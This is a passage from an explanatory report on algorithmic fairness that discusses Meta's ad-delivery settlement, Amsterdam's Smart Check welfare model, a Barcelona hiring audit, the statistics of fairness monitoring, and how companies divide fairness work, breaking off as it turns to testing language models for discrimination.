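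*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that VRS covers only sex and race. The lawsuit had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. VRS also doesn't check combinations of sex and race. An ad that goes half to Black women and half to white men could have no variance by sex or by race, even though Black men and white women never see it. Ebadolahi would extend the duty to ads for education, health care and insurance, though the U.S. Department of Justice and Meta did include home insurance and mortgages in their definition of housing ads.

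Meta's position is that an imperfect measure was better than none. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), the company's head of civil rights, wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving, but that "we cannot wait for consensus to make progress". The evidence on race supports that view, since variance fell in every test. But house-hunters benefit only if more of them see the ads, which the settlement didn't require.

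### Why this rule could be built

The two sides settled most of the details that New York's hiring law left open, including the unit (a single ad), the reporting period (four months), the minimum size and the pass mark. They agreed on the numbers only after Meta had designed the system, so the targets could reflect what the system could do. Meta then had a year to reach the final level.

Meta had more control than most companies that face a fairness rule. It ran the auction, set the bids and kept the records, whereas a hiring tool's provider may not know what cut-off an employer uses. Meta was also making the same kind of decision millions of times, and could correct a skewed audience while the ad was still running. An employer that discovers a disparity after rejecting its applicants can't correct it midway. Even so, according to Austin, the work took more than a year of collaboration with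 the Justice Department.

### After the settlement ended

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, and the court's supervision and the binding targets were due to end with it. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether VRS is still running. The department's summary of the case lists five reviewer reports, the last covering the summer of 2024. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports alongside Austin's article, but by July 2026 it had added none.

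Federal pressure to keep the system is probably weak, because the department's lawyers had just rejected the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact law in employment. Outside researchers could still check whether the housing label changes who sees an ad. Repeating the 36 paired tests at the original budgets would cost $1,440 in advertising.

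## Why a system that passed its tests can fail in use

Meta could correct an ad's audience while the ad was still running. Most organisations instead test a system before launch and rely on that result afterwards, even though the applicants, the cut-off and the staff may all have changed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews several fairness studies of hiring systems and concludes that none is "a portable fairness certificate".

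### What changes after launch

Live applicants may not resemble the people in the training data. Suppose a model screens welfare applications for serious errors. It flags 80% of applications with such errors and 20% of those without. In a test on 1,000 applications, half of them with errors, it flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are right. If only 7% of live applications have errors, the same model flags 56 out of every 1,000 correctly and 186 wrongly, so only 23% of its flags are right.

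The deployer may also choose a different cut-off from the one the provider tested. In the earlier hiring example, a stricter cut-off reduced the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.6 without any change to the model.

Staff then decide what to do with the score. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. A developer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if courts use the tool's thresholds, but judges follow the recommendations only some of the time. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants. The judge releases 3 of those Black defendants and 12 of those white defendants, and detains the other 27 Black and 18 white defendants. The guarantee still holds for the tool's recommendations, but not for the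 judge's decisions.

Selbst and colleagues use the term *framing trap* for the mistake of drawing a system's boundary around the model and its data, which leaves out the people whose decisions determine the outcome. They recommend widening the boundary to include those people. This makes the system harder to reuse because, for example, judges in different courts may treat a model's scores differently.

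A system's decisions can also shape the data used to train the next model. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two districts contain errors, and a city investigates 200 of 1,000 applications from the first district and 100 of 1,000 from the second. It will find about 20 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the training data counts every uninvestigated application as correct, the model will predict twice the error rate for the first district. If the city then investigates more applications there, it will find more errors, and the new data will seem to confirm the model's prediction.

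### When fair parts make an unfair whole

Many deployed systems contain several models or human checks, and a disparity can build up between them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job and go through two screens:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first screen | 800 of 1,000 | 680 of 1,000 | 0.85 |
| Pass the second screen | 400 of 800 | 289 of 680 | 0.85 |
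| Pass both | 400 of 1,000 | 289 of 1,000 | 0.72 |

If a selection process uses two screens in sequence, each with a ratio of 0.85, both screens pass the four-fifths rule but the whole process fails it, because the ratios multiply to about 0.72. To reach 0.8 overall, two screens with equal ratios would each need about 0.89, and three would each need about 0.93. A federal agency that looked at the whole process would see the problem, but separate audits of the two tools would not reveal it.

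Multiplying the two screens' ratios gives the combined ratio only if the auditor calculates the second ratio among people who passed the first screen. A vendor that tests its tool on a general sample could miss a larger disparity. Suppose each screen, tested alone, passes 50 of 100 people from each group, a ratio of 1. If the same 50 people pass both screens in group A, but only 25 people pass both in group B, the combined ratio is 25/50, or 0.5.

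*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more general results of this kind. A system can be unfair even when each part is fair on its own, and it can sometimes be fair when its parts look unfair. The paper concludes that testing components separately is not enough to call a system either fair or unfair. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about hiring, where an employer first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. It also identifies conditions under which fair stages guarantee a fair process.

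Using one fair tool twice can also create a gap between groups. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the other group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, about 94% of the first group get at least one acceptance, compared with about 88% of the second.

Dwork and Ilvento also consider ads that compete for the same space. Suppose a company advertises a job equally to men and women, but sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. The company notices that too few women see its ad and raises its bids for women. It may then reach more women who aren't mothers but still lose the auctions for new mothers. The ad would pass a test that compares men with women, and the company may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would expose the problem.

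These problems are possible, but they may be less serious in practice. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) studied recommendation systems that multiply separate predictions, such as the chance that someone will click on a book and the rating they will give it. In its constructed example, each prediction alone ranks two non-white authors' books first and last out of four, but multiplying the predictions puts both at the bottom. On several datasets, however, including one from a large production system, improving the fairness of every component separately removed most of the whole system's unfairness, though improving any single component was not enough. A company such as Google, where the researchers worked, can change all of its components, but an employer that buys two tools from different vendors has less control.

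### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the best-documented systems to pass a fairness test and then fail in use. The city began designing it in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Dutch government had recently caused a national scandal by wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and Amsterdam wanted to show it could do better.

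Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's existing process for checking welfare applications. A caseworker screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more real errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

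The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up contributions from individual features, so staff could see what had raised someone's score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

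An interpretable model can still learn from bad labels. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal *false positive share*, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. The purpose was to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The measure differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people who should not have been flagged. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ whose applications warrant investigation, then

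$$\text{false positive share}_g = \text{FPR}_g \times (1-p_g)$$

The city's choice had a practical advantage. It could calculate the false positive share by investigating only the applications the model flagged, without knowing how many errors the model had missed.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, and it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. On another measure, it looked unfair to Dutch applicants, because 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

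The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing them. Their errors ran in the opposite direction from the model's. The developers then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted, to reduce the bias by nationality. This table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each point:

| | By nationality | By sex |
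|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot, the reweighted model seemed ready. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry now marks the system as out of use but still lists this equal treatment among the system's advantages.

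Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged than other innocent applicants, and that the reweighting meant to correct bias had already widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

### What happened in the live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot, which lasted from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with real errors. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

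Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which is plausible because the model's training data contained so many suspicious cases. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

A change in base rates could have made the groups unequal on the city's fairness measure even if the model's error rates stayed the same. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the test data warranted investigation. At those base rates, a false positive share of 15% in both groups requires false positive rates of about 37% and 28%. If only 20% of live applicants in each group warranted investigation, the same rates would produce false positive shares of 30% for non-Dutch applicants and 23% for Dutch ones. In the pilot, however, the share was higher for Dutch applicants, so something else must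 have changed as well, such as the kinds of people applying or the way investigators judged their cases.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. If half of the applicants were women, there were 800 people in each group, and a model with the same underlying error rate for both would produce a gap at least this wide about 8% of the time. The warning should therefore be taken seriously, but the gap isn't strong enough evidence to be confident that the model was biased against women.

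The published accounts also disagree about whether the city could compare the model's results with human reviews. The joint article says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot. If that is right, the city couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have made similar mistakes with the same applicants.

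Outsiders know this because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the main findings were the same.

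In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with such bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### Disagreement over the project itself

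Some staff wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, decided the city should not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

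The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. City staff presented their plan to the council in autumn 2021. They responded to its comments by using fewer variables and leaving out age, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate.

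De Koning thought the council would never have approved, because its members feared another scandal and there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one reason for opposing the pilot. She also agreed that the existing process was discriminatory, and added that the council had always said so.

Reweighting could not resolve the council's main objection. Even if the model had wrongly flagged people in every group equally often, it would still have assigned a suspicion score to thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, shared this objection and raised a technical one, that correcting the results for migrants overall might leave migrant women worse off. Correcting that might still leave a problem for migrant women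 in certain neighbourhoods.

Berkers's point also has merit, because a fairness test that stops a biased model does not help applicants much if the alternative is equally biased and nobody tests it.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

Amsterdam tested one step in a longer process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, looked at almost the whole process by which Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, finds candidates for employers. The August 2026 audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It divides the process into seven stages:

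1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses search terms and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and selects a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired. The difference is not statistically significant, and it works out to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, however, so the hiring figure may be incomplete. The shortlists were less even:

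| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap also varied by age and sector. Among candidates aged 46–55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The gap was much smaller for people under 26. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of shortlisted ones. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting, and in most sectors it did not change significantly.

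Some disparities shrank later in the process. Analysts shortlisted the youngest candidates least often and those aged 46–55 most often, but the differences between age groups were smaller among people hired. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

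The audit's results for foreign candidates are less reliable. According to the audit, 242 candidates came from outside the EU and the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which would be less than one person. At least one of those figures must be wrong or describe a different group.

Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have looked fair in an audit of overall hiring rates. That seems right, and New York's audits would also miss the differences by salary and working hours, because they compare results only by sex and race. But the actual audit could not determine what caused the differences. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of whether they did. It also had no record of the search terms or of the profiles the platform left out. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24% of records had no information on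 gender. The differences in the shortlists could therefore have come from the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates.

Results also changed over time without any known change to the software. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each job. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 points, so the lower overall rate explains only part of the improvement. A single audit would have found a much larger problem in 2017 than in 2022.

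### What continuous monitoring would take

Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations monitor fairness continuously at each stage and decide in advance what to do when a disparity exceeds a set limit. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) uses a similar approach in an experiment on simulated hiring committees of AI agents. It records the gap in who passes the first committee separately from the gap in who then passes the second.

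A monitor needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. If two groups of equal size have true selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, using a test at the usual 5% significance level, monitoring requires about 385 people per group. For rates of 10% and 8%, which have the same impact ratio, it requires about 3,200. An employer with 50 applicants from each group every month would take almost eight months to collect the first sample and more than five years to collect the second.

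By the same formula, Amsterdam would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women, two and a half times the size of the pilot, to reliably detect the difference between wrongly flagging 15% of one sex and 18.3% of the other. At the pilot's pace, De Koning's extra 12 months would have supplied enough applications, but would also have exposed thousands more people to a model that might be discriminating. Checking smaller groups, such as migrant women, would have taken even longer.

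Testing more often doesn't solve this. If an employer runs a 5% significance test on each month's new applicants, a system with no disparity has a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter test would trigger fewer false alarms, but the employer would take longer to notice a real problem.

Some outcomes also take a long time to arrive. An employer knows its selection rates as soon as it makes a shortlist, but has to wait months to learn whether the people it hired are good at the job. A lender may wait years to find out who defaults. By then it may have replaced the model, as Upstart did before its monitor had finished analysing the old one.

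Other outcomes are never observed. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Similarly, a city that investigates only flagged applications doesn't learn how many errors it missed in the rest. It can estimate that number by checking some unflagged applications at random. Suppose a model leaves 1,400 applications unflagged, and the city investigates 140 of these at random and finds errors in seven. It can estimate that the model missed about 70 errors, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 30 to 140. Comparing groups would require many more checks, and each one would put somebody through an investigation without any reason to suspect them.

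After Smart Check, Amsterdam planned something similar for its human process. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by specific signals. The city hoped to compare the results to find out whether bias affected whom its staff investigated.

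Finally, whoever monitors a system needs data on how it performs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse this data throughout a system's life, but Galdón-Clavell notes that much of the relevant data belongs to deployers. In Barcelona, the vendor knows how TalentClue ranks profiles, the agency knows whom its analysts shortlisted, and the employers know whom they hired. Monitoring the whole process would require records from all three.

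## Who does the fairness work inside organisations

A fairness requirement has to pass through several teams. A lawyer or policy adviser may write it, but an engineer usually has to choose the statistic that measures fairness, and a product manager decides whether a bad result justifies a delay.

In 2022, Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies for *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025). All of them built recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, such as videos or products. The study didn't include legal or fairness staff, so it gives only the engineers' side.

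### From the legal team to the engineers

Before building a model, the engineers had to ask their company's legal team which data they could use, and the team's answer was final. "If they said no, then it is a clear No," one engineer said, adding that the lawyers explained the risks behind their decisions.

Each company also had a fairness team, but it usually got involved when the model was already running in live tests. Most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on its feedback. Some of that feedback was hard to use because it referred to an older version of the system or described a problem that the engineers recognised but couldn't solve.

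The engineers mostly devised the fairness metrics themselves, often by intuition. They typically ended a project with more than five new metrics designed for that system. About half had trouble reusing their colleagues' metrics because they could find the code but not an explanation of what it was for. Seven also said they did not receive sensitive information such as users' race or gender.

Nine of the 11 spent about 5% of their working time, or two hours of a 40-hour week, on reducing bias. The other two spent up to 10%. They were on call to fix outages, but didn't regard bias as a comparable emergency. One wanted more time for it but accepted that work on the metrics the organisation considered important "brings more impact". An engineer who spends an extra day on fairness therefore gives up a day of work that managers are more likely to reward. Other people may bear the financial cost,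 as Upstart's lenders and investors would have.

### What has changed since 2018

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the usual baseline for this research. It is based on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and many did it on their own initiative.

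Their teams looked for security problems before launch but often learned about unfairness from customers or the press. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness problem. Of the rest, 80% suspected their products had undetected problems.

Seven years later, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Some people gave more than one answer to a question, and others gave none that the researchers could classify:

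| Question | Number of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Who interpreted fairness requirements? | Technical staff and domain experts 9, mixed teams 7, managers 4 |
| Where did the team record them? | Shared digital platforms 11, no official record 10 |
| How did the team check fairness? | Little or no evaluation 12, ordinary performance measures 11, explicit fairness metrics 3 |
| What happened when fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines? | Left out of the decision 16, open to negotiation 6, treated as a core value 4 |
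| What happened when it competed with product features? | Features first 16, fairness first or equal 5, fairness ignored 3, depended on the feature 2 |

A requirement can also change a lot when technical staff interpret it. In one answer, an AI researcher turned a fairness concern into the requirement that a model should "consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". That is a reasonable test of quality, but it doesn't mention any group of people.

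Another said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". If two groups are the same size, a model that is right for 95% of one and 70% of the other would pass this test, with an overall accuracy of 82.5%.

These two studies do not show that companies now care less about fairness. Holstein and colleagues deliberately contacted teams whose products had attracted news coverage for bias, so their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages, and some of their interviewees needed the term explained. Most of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees also worked in teams of four to 12 people, while Yan and colleagues studied companies with billions of users.

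Still, practitioners in all three studies lack demographic data, have no agreed metric and receive little reward for finding a problem. The clearest change is that large companies now have more formal arrangements. In 2018 one technical manager complained that there was a checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. By 2022 all the companies in Yan and colleagues' study had a fairness team, and engineers had checklists and internal tools.

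Formal arrangements don't necessarily give fairness priority. A data science manager in the 2025 study had planning templates that prompted discussions of fairness, and "model cards" that reported results by sex, age and region, but said other work would take priority over fairness unless somebody explicitly made it a product requirement.

### Separating the policy question from the measurement

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook, now Meta, proposes dividing this work into three levels, each with its own owner. Product leaders handle unfairness in a product's goals, policy staff handle unfair rules, and engineers handle the system's failures to carry out those rules. This separates the policy question of which trade-off the company wants from the empirical question of whether the system achieves it.

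Suppose the company removes posts that a model identifies as bullying. Policy staff have to decide how bad it is to leave a bullying post online compared with removing a harmless one. Call this ratio $c$. If a post has probability $p$ of being bullying, the expected cost of leaving it up is $cp$ and the expected cost of removing it is $1-p$. The company should therefore remove the post when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

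If policy staff think that removing a harmless post is four times as bad as leaving a bullying post up, then $c$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 80%.

The engineers then check posts whose scores are close to the model's cut-off. If 80% of these borderline posts from group A are really bullying, the system is following the policy for that group. If the figure for group B is only 60%, the system is removing group B's posts on weaker evidence. In effect, it treats removing a harmless post from group B as only 1.5 times as bad as leaving a bullying post up. Unless policy staff intended this difference and can explain it, the engineers need to investigate it as a fault.

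Bakalar and colleagues prefer this test to comparing error rates, which can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the system wrongly removes 10 of a group's 100 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 10%. If the group's members also write 900 birthday greetings that no system would remove, the rate falls to 1%, although the system treats difficult posts as before.

The same idea applies to the people who review posts, but their cut-off is in their heads, so it has to be estimated. Bakalar and colleagues borrow a model from psychology called signal detection theory. It assumes that harmless and bullying posts produce two overlapping bell curves of suspicion in a reviewer's mind, and that the reviewer removes anything above some point $t$. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the curves, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution, and $q$ is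 the share of a group's posts that are bullying, then

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}), \qquad c = \frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-td+d^2/2}$$

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts and miss 30% of bullying posts in both groups. If half of group A's posts in the sample are bullying, the formula gives a $c$ of about 0.5, so the reviewers remove a post from group A when it is at least 66% likely to be bullying. If only 20% of group B's posts are bullying, $c$ is about 2 and the threshold is 33%. The reviewers make errors at the same rates for both groups but require much less evidence against group B.

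This approach makes the value judgement visible to policy staff, but engineers still make a decision about fairness when they choose to compare thresholds. In the paper's medical example, doctors treat everyone with more than a 20% chance of having a particular cancer. This policy misses 43% of the cancers in men and 22% of those in women. Bakalar and colleagues consider it fair because the doctors weigh the harms to both sexes in the same way, but a regulator that required equal false negative rates would reject it. The reviewers' test also treats an expert's judgement of each post as correct, so it can't detect a bias that the expert and the reviewers share.

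The paper uses hypothetical examples and doesn't report whether the method improved a live product. It also leaves to future work how a company would make these deliberations routine. This omission is significant because the method depends on policy staff agreeing on a value for $c$, and somebody has to decide if they can't.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook whose second version the company published in June 2022, has three fairness goals. They cover the quality of service for different groups, the allocation of resources and opportunities, and outputs that stereotype or demean people. Teams have to identify the groups at risk, evaluate the system for them and document the results. The standard does not set one acceptable gap between groups for every product, so although a reviewer can easily check whether a team completed an evaluation, deciding whether the remaining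 gap is acceptable takes judgement.

### What checklists and toolkits change

Many companies give engineers a checklist or software toolkit for these evaluations. Yan and colleagues found that engineers could fairly easily use internal tools to look for violations of established rules, such as discrimination against candidates of a particular race. The tools helped less with vague goals, such as protecting content creators, because the engineers first had to work out what to measure.

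Checklists got a similar reception. One engineer said they helped with thinking through a decision and "made me somehow more confident" in it. Another valued their non-technical advice but found them too general for a particular product. These comments show that checklists can prompt useful thought, but not that they make products fairer. Extra confidence could be harmful if the decision was wrong. Bakalar and colleagues, who were building such tools, wrote that it would be "irresponsible to claim" that tools and checklists alone could fully deal with fairness risks.

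The available advice also concentrates on the model. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 non-academic documents, such as company blog posts and industry reports. It found 55 passages on reducing bias during model training, 31 on monitoring and evaluation, and 30 on data, but only 14 on requirements and policy. These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what they do. However, the paper also notes the same emphasis in popular toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. These toolkits help engineers find and reduce bias in a model, but offer little help with deciding what the system should be required to do.

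A team that relies on a toolkit may overlook solutions outside the model. Holstein and colleagues describe image-captioning software that kept labelling female doctors as nurses. A toolkit could have measured the gap in errors between men and women, and the team could have retrained the model to reduce it. Instead, the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", which removed the stereotype but made the captions less informative.

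A toolkit also may not show how users will react to a correction. A search company found that a search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men, and experimented with ways to change this. In user studies, many people objected to the idea of the company "manipulating" the results. The team had to decide whether image search should reflect society as it is or show a wider range of people, and they could not settle that with a fairness metric.

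### When the provider and the deployer are different organisations

Fairness work is harder to divide when a provider sells its system to someone else than when one company controls both the model and its use. Holstein and colleagues found an example in companies that make software for American schools. School policies and privacy law typically prevent these companies from collecting individual pupils' demographic data. A company may know the demographic make-up of a whole school, but one interviewee pointed out that only the gifted pupils, or only those who need extra help, might be using the product.

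This can make a provider's estimate badly wrong. Suppose a program recommends pupils for advanced work at two schools of equal size. Group A makes up 70% of pupils at the first school and 30% at the second, and the rest belong to group B. The program recommends 60% of its users at the first school and 40% at the second. If the provider assumes that every pupil uses the program and that each group has the same recommendation rate at both schools, it can solve two equations:

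$$0.7a + 0.3b = 0.6, \qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.4$$

The solution is a recommendation rate of 75% for group A and 25% for group B, which looks like severe discrimination, but the true gap could be zero. This would happen if only some pupils use the program, its users at both schools are split evenly between the two groups, and it recommends both groups at the same rate within each school.

The schools know which pupils use the program and may know their race, so they could calculate the real rates. But they can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and a single school may have too few users to distinguish a disparity from chance. A school that does find a disparity can change how it uses the recommendations, ask the provider for a correction or stop using the product.

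The provider and the schools therefore need each other's information to complete the test. Schools could calculate totals for each group and send them to the provider without identifying any pupils. Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees wanted something similar, so that local staff such as hospital workers could use what they know about people to improve a system without revealing that information. The contract would have to specify who calculates the totals, how often, and who has to act on a bad result. The provider would also have to keep each school's results separate, since pooling them could hide disparities that run in opposite directions, as it did for the warehouse and office jobs.

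### Would more resources solve the problem?

One could object that these problems come from a lack of staff and time, and that fixed rules would work well if companies spent more on them. There is good evidence for part of this objection. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees wanted to use approximate demographic data to look for bias, but the team had nobody to "throw at this". *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), which describes work on a production system at Google, reports that larger models could improve the system's fairness metrics. The researchers also developed a new training penalty that improved the metrics for two sensitive groups.

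But the Google researchers had a problem that more staff would not necessarily have solved. They couldn't reliably tell which group was involved when the model made a live decision, so they couldn't use different thresholds for different groups. Facebook had plenty of engineers too, but Bakalar and colleagues say unresolved tensions between privacy and fairness left them without the data to study some groups.

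Practitioners don't usually name lack of time as the main obstacle to fairness work. When Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 interviewees what made fairness hard to apply, 12 described problems with data, four described unclear definitions or metrics, and one mentioned time. In Yan and colleagues' study, seven of the engineers said that more time would help but were neutral about spending more. These answers may understate the effect of deadlines, since 16 of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees left fairness out when it competed with goals such as performance and delivery dates.

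Engineers' responses to legal teams suggest that authority matters too. The same busy engineers who treated fairness feedback as optional followed the lawyers' instructions. But those instructions were binding and clear, so the comparison can't show which quality mattered more. Some engineers wanted equally clear fairness guidelines. Yan and colleagues warn of a "fundamental tension" between wanting fairness rules as rigid as privacy rules and being able to implement them.

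A binding rule can also lead an organisation to provide the resources needed to follow it. One developer in the 2025 study said "we didn't have a requirement for fairness", so the team never had to weigh fairness against anything else. Meta's advertising system had its strongest effect on housing ads, the only ones with binding targets.

The objection is therefore strongest for tasks a company knows how to do but has neglected, such as documenting metrics or bringing in the fairness team before launch. More engineers could build a better test for the bullying model, but policy staff would still have to decide how many harmless posts the company is willing to remove to catch one more bullying post.

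## Fairness rules and general-purpose language models

When a company uses a model only to remove bullying posts, it can debate a single threshold. A large language model has many possible uses. Its provider trains it on vast amounts of text, and it then responds to a *prompt*, a written instruction that can ask for almost anything. The same model may score CVs for an employer, draft letters for a bank and answer a patient's question about symptoms.

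*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh et al., 2024) explains that existing discrimination law applies directly when an employer lets a language model decide who gets an interview. A fixed rule is much harder to apply when the model only produces text that somebody else uses to make the decision.

### Text has no selection rate

To illustrate this, Zollo and colleagues generated 250 CVs for a social work job and made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised the CVs, and another model, standing in for a hiring manager, read each summary and decided whether to offer an interview.

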